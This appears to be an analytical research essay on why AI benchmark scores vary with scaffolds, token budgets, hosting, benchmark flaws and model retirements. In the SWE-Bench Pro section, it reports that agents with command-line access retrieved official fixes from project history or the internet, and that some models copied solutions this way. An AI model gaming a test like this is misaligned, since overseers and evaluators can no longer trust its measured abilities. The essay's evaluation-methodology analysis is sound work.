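| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

OpenAI's published score for GPT-5.4 mini is 16 points higher than the model's score with the Terminus-2 scaffold. Switching to Codex, OpenAI's own tool, narrows the gap by 12 points. For GPT-5.4 nano, the same switch narrows a 15-point gap to 0.3 points. Most of the difference therefore comes from the scaffold, and anyone who uses Codex can roughly reproduce OpenAI's figures.

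Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3 points higher in CAIS's plain scaffold than in Anthropic's published result, so a developer's figure isn't always the highest available. The source also changes which model looks best, since GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 4 points in the published scores but trails it by 6 in CAIS's common setup.

### One evaluator can produce both scores

ARC Prize measured both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 and published them on the same day, so the 37-point gap between them is not a case of an independent tester failing to confirm a developer's claim. OpenAI cites the higher score, 99.9%, in its launch announcement.

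According to ARC Prize, the score from the minimal standard setup shows how models compare with one another, while the score from the setup with OpenAI's memory features shows how well Astra plays when it runs as OpenAI designed it to.

The setup also affects how much other settings matter. In the standard setup, Astra scores 17.5% at its low reasoning level, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at maximum. Surprisingly, it scores 35.2% with reasoning off, twice its score at the low level. With OpenAI's memory features, it scores between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level, including off. Someone who recorded the reasoning level but not the memory features would have missed the setting that affected the scores most.

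### Other reasons for the gaps

According to Epoch AI, prompts and randomness settings affect recent reasoning models less than they affected earlier models. But neither is standardized yet. Four widely used programs for running GPQA Diamond each use a different prompt, and their default randomness settings range from 0 to 1.0. OpenAI's program also used different system prompts for some models, including a long one for two Claude models.

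Majority voting, where the evaluator asks a model the same question many times and submits the most common answer, usually raises the model's score. Averaging the scores from 25 attempts makes the result more precise but doesn't raise it. Epoch AI notes that developers could have used majority voting to inflate their GPQA Diamond scores, but it found no evidence that they had.

Developers also change their methods between releases, so scores from one developer may not all follow the same protocol. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a machine-written summary of Anthropic's announcements, notes that Anthropic had dropped an earlier custom scaffold by the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's 81.4% for Opus 4.6 was an average of 25 attempts with a modified prompt, while the collection compared with Willison's figures above lists 80.8%.

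Faults in the connection to a model usually lower its score. To measure them, Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies, keeping everything else the same and counting errors as wrong answers. Every model's score depended on the host. Some hosts returned empty replies, and others cut answers short before the model had used its allowance. One never received the reasoning level that Epoch AI had requested, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high. (For its regular benchmark scores, Epoch AI normally makes sure that no errors remain.)

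Hosts did noticeably worse with a newer model, GLM-4.6, than with an established one, probably because they hadn't yet fixed its bugs. Independent evaluators want to test models as soon as they come out, which is when this problem is worst.

A model's score can depend on which official interface the evaluator uses. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface. MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a simulation of customer service, between its own interface and the standard one that many evaluators use. These are the developers' own claims, but they suggest that a lower independent score doesn't necessarily mean the developer exaggerated.

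Selective reporting is harder to measure because the missing scores are missing. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite earlier research which found that companies had tested several variants of a model in ways that overfitted particular benchmarks. Companies had also compared new models with outdated scores for their competitors' models. Re-running a published benchmark checks the number but not the decision to publish it. (Whether statistical methods can correct for that decision is a question for combining the two kinds of scores.)

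A developer may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous capabilities, since a high one could require expensive safeguards or delay a release. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a model can look less dangerous than it is if the developer reports only tests done with safeguards switched on. A model that refuses to answer questions about viruses is marked wrong even if it knows the answers. Outside evaluators who test the public version get the same refusals, so an independent score could be lower than one from a developer who tested the model without safeguards.

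### How the gaps change the measured growth

The clearest example for a dangerous capability comes from virology. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined OpenAI's system card for o3, which includes the Virology Capabilities Test. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio built this test, which asks questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. OpenAI asked its models to choose a single answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%.

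SecureBio later tested both models in the much harder format it recommends, where the model must identify every correct answer. The scores were 35% for o1 and 44% for o3.

The published scores therefore showed no progress in a skill relevant to biological weapons, while the independent ones showed a gain of 9 points. Reed and colleagues suggest that models had reached the limit of what the easier format could measure. That's plausible, though 59% would be a low ceiling for a multiple-choice test. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

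The same subtraction is possible for a few other pairs of models from one developer. The GPQA Diamond row uses the scores Epoch AI lists, and the other rows use the figures above.

| Test | Models | Growth in published scores | Growth in independent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) to Claude Opus 4.1 | 9.9 points | 18.2 points |
| Virology Capabilities Test | o1 to o3 | 0 points | 9 points |
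| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 1.8 points | 5.3 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −0.1 points | −1.2 points |

On the first three tests, the published scores show much less growth than the independent ones. They understate progress here, although the usual worry is that developers' figures exaggerate it. But four pairs that happen to have both kinds of scores are not a representative sample, and some of the smaller differences could be chance. The press comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra exaggerated the gain, showing 92 points when the like-for-like figure was 55.

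A common scaffold can exaggerate growth as well. In CAIS's runs, moving from Terminus-2 to Codex raised GPT-5.4's score by 4 points and GPT-5's by 25. The improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 is therefore about 21 points larger in Terminus-2 than in Codex. Both are independent measurements by the same team on the same tasks. (Whether such a plain setup is fair to the older model is a separate question.)

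A widely quoted growth figure for SWE-Bench Pro mixes scores from different sources. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes frontier models rising from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to Wombatech, a site that tracks the benchmark, the 80.3% is Claude Fable 5's score with Anthropic's own scaffold. In June 2026 the best score on the standardised leaderboard run by Scale AI, the company that made the test, was GPT-5.4's 59.1%. Ending the series at that score would cut the rise from 57 points to 36. The two scores come from different models, though, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference.

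### An independent score can be the wrong one

An independent evaluation avoids the developer's incentives, but it can still use a poor setup. OpenAI makes this complaint about the official ARC-AGI-3 runs, in which GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. ARC Prize chose a generic setup to make comparisons fairer and weaknesses easier to see. That setup didn't keep the model's earlier reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again at every move. OpenAI trains its models to keep that reasoning, and its products let them do so.

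OpenAI benefits from this argument, but it is a good one if the question is what a person could do with the model, because a person would use the product with its memory on. ARC Prize's later results for Astra also support it, and ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score, clearly labelled.

Evaluators can also get scores that are too high. While setting up SWE-Bench Pro, CAIS found that agents with unrestricted command-line access could look up the official fix in the project's history or download it from the internet. CAIS hid the history and blocked the relevant sites, but warned that stronger models might find other ways to get the fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions this way.

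Flaws in a benchmark affect both published and independent scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, such as a test that requires a function name missing from the instructions.

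That is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge should have struggled to score much above 84%. Yet Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard of independent runs, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% in September 2026. If the leaderboard used all 500 problems with the same tests, the model must have solved at least 67 of the 82. Good guessing might explain some of those solutions, but memory more likely explains many of them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of official fixes that they had evidently seen in training. Re-running the models doesn't remove this advantage.

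SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the replacement, had similar problems. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. Some broken tasks rejected correct solutions and others accepted incomplete ones, so the errors can raise or lower scores. CAIS's growth figures use these same tasks. The figures compare the models more fairly than the published ones do, but they may not accurately measure how much the models improved at programming.

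Organisations that build benchmarks make such mistakes too. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* relays Epoch AI's account of auditing its own mathematics benchmark. Correcting the errors raised scores across the board but left the rankings much the same. Epoch AI then had to produce new scores for some earlier models.

### What developers would have to disclose

Someone compiling scores could avoid many bad comparisons if developers described their tests properly. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its first version has 28 criteria, ranging from the threat a test is meant to help assess to the interpretation of the results. For each criterion, a report gets a full point, half a point or nothing.

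About a third of the criteria would help someone decide whether two scores are comparable. They require a developer to state:

- the exact version of the model and any safeguards active during the test
- how many questions it used, how many the full test has and how it chose any subset
- the answer format and the scoring method
- how it elicited the model's capabilities
- the average or best score, the uncertainty and the number of runs
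- any results under alternative conditions.

Developers can leave out sensitive details if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement.

Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against the standard, which didn't exist when the companies wrote them. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed. Even so, the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one test, counting partial credit. The Opus report met at most 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. None of the three gave full details of elicitation, although scaffolds and settings can change a score considerably.

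The first version of STREAM doesn't cover hacking or autonomous work, where scaffolds tend to matter most, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be easy to extend. It also covers only how a test is reported, so a badly designed test can receive a perfect score if the developer describes it honestly.

Readers can learn from a developer's disclosure that two scores aren't comparable, but they still need a new run to get comparable ones. OpenAI stated in the o3 system card that it had used the single-answer format for the virology test. A careful reader could have noticed that the format was easy, but nobody could have calculated the 9-point gain without running both models again.

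## Is one common test setup fair to older models?

Evaluators usually build their test setups with recent models in mind, so an older model can lose points for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested, such as an unfamiliar answer format. A common setup can also underrate the newest models, mainly by stopping them while they are still making progress on a task. Underrating old models makes the growth rate look too high, while underrating new ones has the opposite effect.

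### What "fair" can mean

In the simplest sense, a test setup is fair if every model gets the same prompts, scaffold and token budget, so that differences in scores come from the models rather than from changes in the setup. This is the right approach for finding out what changed between one model and the next, and Epoch AI's newsletter recommends a standard scaffold for this purpose.

Alternatively, evaluators can put equal effort into eliciting each model's capabilities, even if the models end up with different scaffolds. METR's choice between ReAct and Triframe follows this idea. If evaluators do this work around a model's release date, with the methods of the day, they learn what it could do at release. If they do it years later, they will use techniques that nobody knew at the time. Effort is also hard to equalise. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, notes that Kwa and colleagues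 spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of their models and less on the others.

An evaluator could also compare the highest score that anyone has got from each model by any means. This shows what the model could do with today's tools, which matters for an open model because anyone with a copy can run it inside the latest agent software. But people mostly stop trying to improve an old model's score once a better model comes out, so records of the highest scores are probably least complete for the oldest models.

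In the earlier worked example, the gain was 30 points using scores at release, and 20 or 15 under identical conditions, depending on the protocol. It was also 15 using the best known scores. Each figure is fair in some sense, but a forecaster who doesn't say which one they're using can be wrong by a factor of two.

### How a current setup can understate older models

Answer formats are the clearest example. Like Yi-34B-Chat, two Mistral models scored below the 25% expected from guessing in Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond runs because they often broke the format rule. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 averaged 15% and open-mistral-7b averaged 13%. A model that guessed blindly and got the format right 52% of the time would also score 13%, so these scores are almost no evidence of how much science the models know. If a later model scored 50%, the gain over open-mistral-7b would be 37 points, about 12 of which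 would come from learning to follow the format.

Counting instruction-following as part of a model's capability makes sense for tests of autonomous work, because a model that can't write a valid command can't do much damage alone. It makes little sense for tests of dangerous knowledge, because a person asking about virology can still read a badly formatted answer.

Using tools is another learned skill. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families with two scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line, while OpenCode is a full coding product with many more tools. On tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSeek-R1 gained little from OpenCode and made only about 8 tool calls per task with it, half as many as with mini-SWE-agent. The later DeepSeek-V3.2 made about 101 with OpenCode. Hu and colleagues suggest that R1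 was too weak to use a complex scaffold reliably. R1 may also have had little training in calling tools, in which case its score in a modern agent could understate how well it programs.

Older models also tend to have shorter context windows, so they can take in less text at once. An agent's record of its actions can outgrow the window, and the evaluator then has to drop or summarise part of the record. In some runs, Starace dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 200,000 tokens, because long records were overflowing the windows of two smaller Claude models.

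*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) had every model summarise its earlier work once the record passed 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window in the study. This treats the models identically, but a model with a longer window gets no benefit from the extra length. Summarising can also lose information that the model needs later. When Hu and colleagues gave mini-SWE-agent a method of compressing the record, two recent models lost about 4 and 5 points on ProgramBench, in which a model must write a whole program from scratch.

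### Do weaker models depend more on the scaffold?

Epoch AI's newsletter argues that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. If this is right, using the same simple scaffold for every model lowers older models' scores the most and exaggerates how much models have improved.

Scores on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard support the idea. This table uses the scores that Hu and colleagues collected for two successive Claude models. "Tools" is the name of one scaffold.

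| Scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% | 64.9% | 12.1 points |
| Tools | 63.2% | 72.4% | 9.2 points |
| SWE-agent | 62.4% | 69.0% | 6.6 points |
| OpenHands | 66.4% | 70.4% | 4.0 points |

The simplest scaffold shows three times as much growth as OpenHands, although the models are the same. An evaluator could run both models with any one of these scaffolds and truthfully claim to have treated them identically.

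A survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), shows a similar pattern over a longer period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on this benchmark range from 33.6% to 53.6% across six scaffolds, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together range only from 73.2% to 77.6% across three. The comparison is rough because the second range pools two models and covers fewer scaffolds.

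Part of this pattern arises because a model that already scores 75% has less room to improve. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models built scaffolds for other models. The scaffolds raised GPT-5.4 mini's average score from 0.488 to 0.750 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 0.761 to 0.871. The weaker model gained more than twice as much, but the scaffolds removed nearly the same share of each model's remaining errors, 51% for GPT-5.4 mini and 46% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. By this measure, the difference is larger in the leaderboard figures, where moving from mini-SWE-agent to OpenHands removed 29% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and only 16% of Claude Sonnet 4's.

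Hu and colleagues' own experiments are a cleaner test because the researchers ran every model on the same tasks. On 300 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. Across the DeepSeek models, the advantage rose and then fell. OpenCode did little for R1, helped several of the models in between, and added only 0.6 points for V4-Pro, the strongest.

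The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where the work is harder and more open-ended, and only the newest models benefited consistently from OpenCode. On all 200 tasks, it raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 8.8 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 7.3. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models specifically to repair software faults, which would make them less dependent on the scaffold for that kind of task.

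Before collecting any data, Starace registered the prediction that stronger models depend less on the scaffold. The study tested five current models on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistant work such as searching the web and reading files. The models used three scaffolds. One was ReAct, one split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one wrote a full plan before carrying it out. This table shows the difference in points between the best and worst scaffold for the three Claude models, excluding runs that hit a software fault.

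| Model, weakest first | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |

The easier questions fit the prediction well, but the harder ones don't. Starace concludes that the gap is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve. I would put more weight on that general conclusion than on the 28 points.

If the faulty runs count as failures, Opus's gap on the harder questions falls to 14 points and Haiku's to 20, so the weakest model is again the most sensitive. ReAct, the worst scaffold for Opus, also had different tools from the other two, so some of the gap may come from the tools. The comparison also covers three sizes of current model rather than three generations.

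Epoch AI's claim therefore holds fairly well for fixing software bugs and poorly for longer, less structured work. A model probably needs some minimum ability before a complex scaffold helps it, and stops needing that help once the tasks become easy for it. How much the scaffold helps an older model therefore depends on the task, so no fixed number of points can correct for it. Running the oldest and newest models in a second scaffold would at least show how much the growth figure depends on the choice of scaffold.

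### Do plain scaffolds hold new models back?

METR found that Claude Code and Codex did not significantly beat its own scaffolds, which addresses the opposite worry, that a general-purpose setup underuses the abilities of new models. METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens by raising Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million, and the preliminary estimate barely changed. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had shown no major improvement either.

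The likely reason is that developers built these tools for users who check in on the work, whereas METR's tasks involve no people. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a nonexistent user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway.

This seems to conflict with the Center for AI Safety's runs because the two used different baselines. Codex raised GPT-5's score on SWE-Bench Pro by 25 points in the Center's runs, which compared it with a bare command line. METR compared Codex with Triframe, which METR had originally developed for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. A general scaffold can evidently do as well as a commercial one if somebody has put enough work into it. METR's result is reassuring about recent models, but it doesn't show that the same scaffolds suit GPT-4.

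### What better agents got out of existing models

InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level hacking exercises, shows how far a score can rise without a new model. Its published scores look like rapid progress. GPT-4 solved 40% in 2023, and a different agent reached 72% in September 2024. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported 95% that December. Google DeepMind had separately tested Gemini 1.0, which scored only 29%.

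These scores come from the same benchmark but were measured under very different conditions. DeepMind used 81 of the tasks and Turtayev and colleagues used 85, because some tasks had stopped working and others required abilities that the agents lacked. The 95% score also came from two models, with o1-preview making the plans and GPT-4o doing the rest, and they were allowed five attempts at each task.

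The results for GPT-4o alone are more informative. It solved 30% of tasks with a version of the benchmark's original agent and one attempt per task, and about 92% with a better agent and five attempts. Turtayev and colleagues got this improvement from well-known methods, mainly better prompting, more tools and repeated attempts. They found signs that GPT models had seen some of the answers in training, which may have raised the scores. But GPT-4o had the same training in both tests, so this is unlikely to explain most of the 62-point rise.

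With the original agent, GPT-4 scored 47%, well above the newer GPT-4o, so anyone comparing the two in that setup would have concluded that hacking ability had declined. The improved agent also used a GPT-4o feature that keeps the model's output in a valid format, and its score fell from 95% to 85% without that feature. A setup that depends on such a feature can disadvantage any model that lacks it.

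### A small token budget understates newer models

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the time horizon of AI models on hacking tasks. AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results remain comparable over time. It acknowledges that this understates what the best models can do, and that higher limits help recent models more than older ones. AISI also uses the limit because, without it, the newest models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon.

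A token limit affects newer models more because they can complete longer tasks, which take more tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This hardly changes the score of a model that would have failed those tasks anyway, but it can hide most of a stronger model's gains. AISI tested models on one simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and none could finish it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

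AISI's earlier work with Irregular found the same difference between generations. Models released before November 2025 gained less from large budgets than those released that month, and models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

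McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, extended the question beyond hacking by running three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. Every model used the same ReAct-style scaffold, with a budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens depending on the benchmark, and could keep working after submitting an answer. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its answer was right and five times without. The study also reused AISI's results for ten models on 71 hacking tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens.

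McFadyen and colleagues measured how quickly each model's success rate rose with the budget once the model had begun solving tasks, then used a rank correlation to check whether the success rate rose faster for newer models. A correlation of 1 means that it rose faster for every newer model than for every older one, and 0 means no relationship.

| Benchmark | Average gain beyond the usual budget | Correlation between release date and rate of gain |
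|---|---|---|
| AISI hacking tasks | – | 0.94 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 11.7 points | 0.60 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 points | 0.60 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 0.3 points | 0.20 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 points | 0.07 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 0.3 points | −0.07 |

The result for hacking is very strong, but the others are much less certain. With six models, chance would produce a correlation of at least 0.6 about 7% of the time, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a larger budget helped a great deal but didn't help newer models noticeably more than older ones. The claim that small budgets hide progress is therefore well supported for hacking, plausible for mathematics and command-line work, and unsupported for medical advice.

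AISI estimates that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the 80% time horizon for hacking at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the doubling time were four months at the smaller budget, it would be two and a half months at the larger one.

These figures are less certain than the finding that newer models gain more. AISI's earlier post gave the longest task in the suite as 12 hours, so the 14-hour horizon is probably longer than any task the models attempted. The 2-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with that post, which reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, each estimated at over eight hours, on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. AISI may have calculated the 2-hour figure from runs with a much larger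 token allowance, counting a run as a failure if it hadn't succeeded by 2.5 million tokens. That could explain the discrepancy, because a model may use more tokens on the same task when its allowance is larger.

### Why no single budget is neutral

Suppose a hypothetical older model's time horizon rises from 10 minutes to 20 when its budget goes from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. In AISI's data, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The newer model's horizon is then 4 times as long at the small budget and 12 times as long at the large one. If the models came out a year apart, the doubling time is six months at the small budget and a little over three at the large one. The doubling times will differ whenever a larger budget lengthens one model's horizon by a greater factor than the other's. There is no single true growth rate independent of the budget,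 because how well a model uses extra tokens is part of what has improved.

How the evaluator divides the token budget also affects the comparison. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On average, splitting the budget helped on all five benchmarks, but it tended to help newer models less. On FrontierMath, it lowered the scores of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Using many short attempts instead of one long one therefore favours older models.

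### Would matched budgets solve the problem?

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budgets across a wide range, and reporting the whole curve instead of one score. This is a clear improvement, because readers can see whether a model had stopped improving or had run out of tokens. They can also choose the budget that fits their question, such as a low one to see what a person with little money could do or a high one for a well-funded group. Each budget doesn't need a separate run, because the record of one long run shows how far the model had got at every smaller budget.

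A score taken partway through a long run can differ from a score from a short run, though. METR tells its agents how many tokens they have left and worries that an agent with too few might submit its work early. To learn how a model performs on a small token budget, an evaluator should check at least a few runs with that budget in force.

Giving models the same number of tokens also doesn't equalize cost, since token prices vary between models. Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI explains that this figure should fall at first as the budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that will never succeed. Cost per success may be more useful than a token count for judging who could afford an attack.

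The remedy deals only with budgets. McFadyen and colleagues used a single scaffold and acknowledge that different scaffolds could change their results. Their models also span only April 2025 to April 2026, so the study doesn't show whether a model from 2023, with a short context window and little training in using tools, could do anything useful with 50 million tokens.

AISI is now trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a larger token budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. This is closer to equal elicitation than to identical conditions, because each model would get as many tokens as it could use. An old model that stopped improving at 5 million tokens wouldn't need a run of 50 million, which would make re-running several generations much cheaper. But the evaluator would have to continue past the point where the model's performance first levels off to be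 reasonably sure that it stays level.

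## What happens when an older model can no longer be tested?

An evaluator can re-run an older model only while somebody still offers it to customers, and developers now tend to withdraw models within two years of release. By 22 January 2027, Anthropic and OpenAI will have withdrawn all seven models in the earlier table of old and new time horizons, less than a year after METR published the new estimates. Developers' published scores remain available after a model is withdrawn, but outsiders can no longer check them.

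A model that is still available may refuse to do a test of dangerous capabilities, in which case its score reflects its safeguards as well as its ability.

### How access ends

Outside evaluators normally access a commercial model through its developer's API, the interface that lets one program send requests to another. Developers usually call a model "deprecated" once they announce its retirement, though it keeps working until the shutdown date. After that, requests either fail or go to a different model.

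Some models never had a public interface. Epoch AI has no runs of its own for the large language models PaLM, which Google described in 2022, and Gopher, which DeepMind described in 2021, because the companies only used them internally. For models like these, outsiders have to rely on the developers' figures.

Developers also sometimes close a model to new users before retiring it. OpenAI restricted GPT-4-32k, a version of GPT-4 that accepted longer texts, to existing users a year before shutting it down. Google blocks new access to a model on its cloud service one month before retirement. In September 2026, Google also limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. An established evaluator can therefore produce a score that a newcomer cannot check, even though the model is still available to existing users.

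### The current schedules

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months for specialised versions, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. GPT-5 and o3, which shut down on 11 December 2026, got six months' notice. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 follow on 14 January 2027 with only three months' notice, and OpenAI doesn't explain why.

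Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, according to its *Model deprecations*. Claude Opus 4.5 got exactly 60 days. Anthropic also gives an earliest expected retirement date for most current models, generally a year after release.

Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest possible shutdown dates but no minimum notice period. Google announced the end of Gemini 2.0 Flash 103 days ahead and the end of Gemini 3 Pro Preview 11 days ahead.

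This table shows when the seven models with both old and new time horizons stop being available through their developers' own interfaces. The dates for the two versions of GPT-4 come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

| Model | Released | Access ends | Months available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 36 |
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 35 |
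| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 14 |

Seven models from two companies is a small sample, but the newer ones were available for a much shorter time than GPT-4. If that continues, each new re-run series will cover fewer generations of models.

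The same schedules affect tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI shut down o1 on 23 October 2026, so outsiders can no longer repeat SecureBio's virology comparison of o1 and o3 through OpenAI's standard interface. Google withdrew Gemini 1.0 Pro from its cloud service in April 2025, so outsiders will probably never be able to update Google DeepMind's score for Gemini 1.0 on the InterCode-CTF hacking exercises using the better agents that greatly improved GPT-4o's results.

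A model can sometimes still be tested after its developer retires it. Amazon Bedrock, which sells access to Claude models, sets its own retirement dates, so a model may remain available there after Anthropic has retired it. In some cases, OpenAI may provide dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, by arrangement with its sales team.

A test setting can be withdrawn while an older model is still available. Anthropic removed temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from the October 2026 version of its API. Even in earlier versions of the API, models from Claude 4.7 onward accept only the default temperature. An evaluator whose protocol uses another temperature can't apply it to both old and new Claude models, and to compare them has to re-run the old ones at the default while they are still available.

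### When an old name leads to a new model

Anthropic's API returns an error for requests to a retired model, while Google's often sends them to a newer model. Since 1 December 2026, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements. Google also redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash in October, eight weeks after releasing it.

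Redirecting requests for an older model to a newer one suits a business that wants its software to keep working, but it can distort measurements of progress over time. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro would score 40% on a test and Gemini 3.8 Flash would score 70%. If requests for the first are redirected to the second, an evaluator who requests both by name in December 2026 gets about 70% twice, plots the first score at June 2025, and concludes that nothing improved in over a year. An error message would have been much more useful, because the evaluator would have known that the older model was unavailable.

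A date in a model's name isn't complete protection either. In under three months, Google used one dated name for three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The name, which included "03-25", first led to a preview. Google pointed it to a newer preview on 6 May 2025 and to the final version by 26 June.

Google announces these changes, so an evaluator who reads the release notes can catch them. The change also shows up in the bill, because Google charges the new model's rates. Some of the old model's settings may also cause errors. Unannounced swaps, which Kapoor and colleagues found at some providers, are harder to detect. As a precaution, an evaluator can save a model's answers to a small set of questions at release and ask the same questions before each later re-run. If the scores differ by more than they normally do between runs, something has changed, though the evaluator still won't know whether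 it was the model, the host or the safeguards.

### What missing models do to a trend

Retirements remove the oldest models first, and those models do the most to fix the slope of a long trend. If the errors in the scores are independent and equally large, the standard error of a fitted straight line's slope is

SE = σ / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here σ is the typical error in one model's score, xᵢ is a model's release date, and x̄ is the average release date. For time horizons, the score is the logarithm of the horizon, so steady doubling gives a straight line. Models released far from the average date add the most to the sum under the square root.

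Suppose seven models were released one year apart. The squared distances of their release dates from the average date, in years, add up to 9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 9 = 28. Losing the three oldest models reduces this sum to 5 and makes the standard error of the trend's slope 2.4 times as large, if the scatter around the trend stays the same. Losing the middle three reduces the sum only to 26 and raises the standard error by 4%, because the four remaining models span six years rather than three.

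METR faced this problem with Time Horizon 1.1. It made no new estimates for models from before 2023, so it couldn't directly compare the old and new growth rates over the whole period. These missing estimates matter less for forecasting the next year or two. METR's estimates show faster growth since 2024 than over the full period since 2019, so including GPT-2 and GPT-3 could make a short-term forecast worse by lowering the estimated growth rate.

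The bigger problem is that the range of models available for testing keeps moving forward. If an evaluator introduces an entirely new protocol in February 2027, the oldest general-purpose models on Anthropic's and OpenAI's own interfaces will, on current schedules, be Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, and GPT-5.1, from November 2025. A like-for-like series from those two developers would cover about 16 months.

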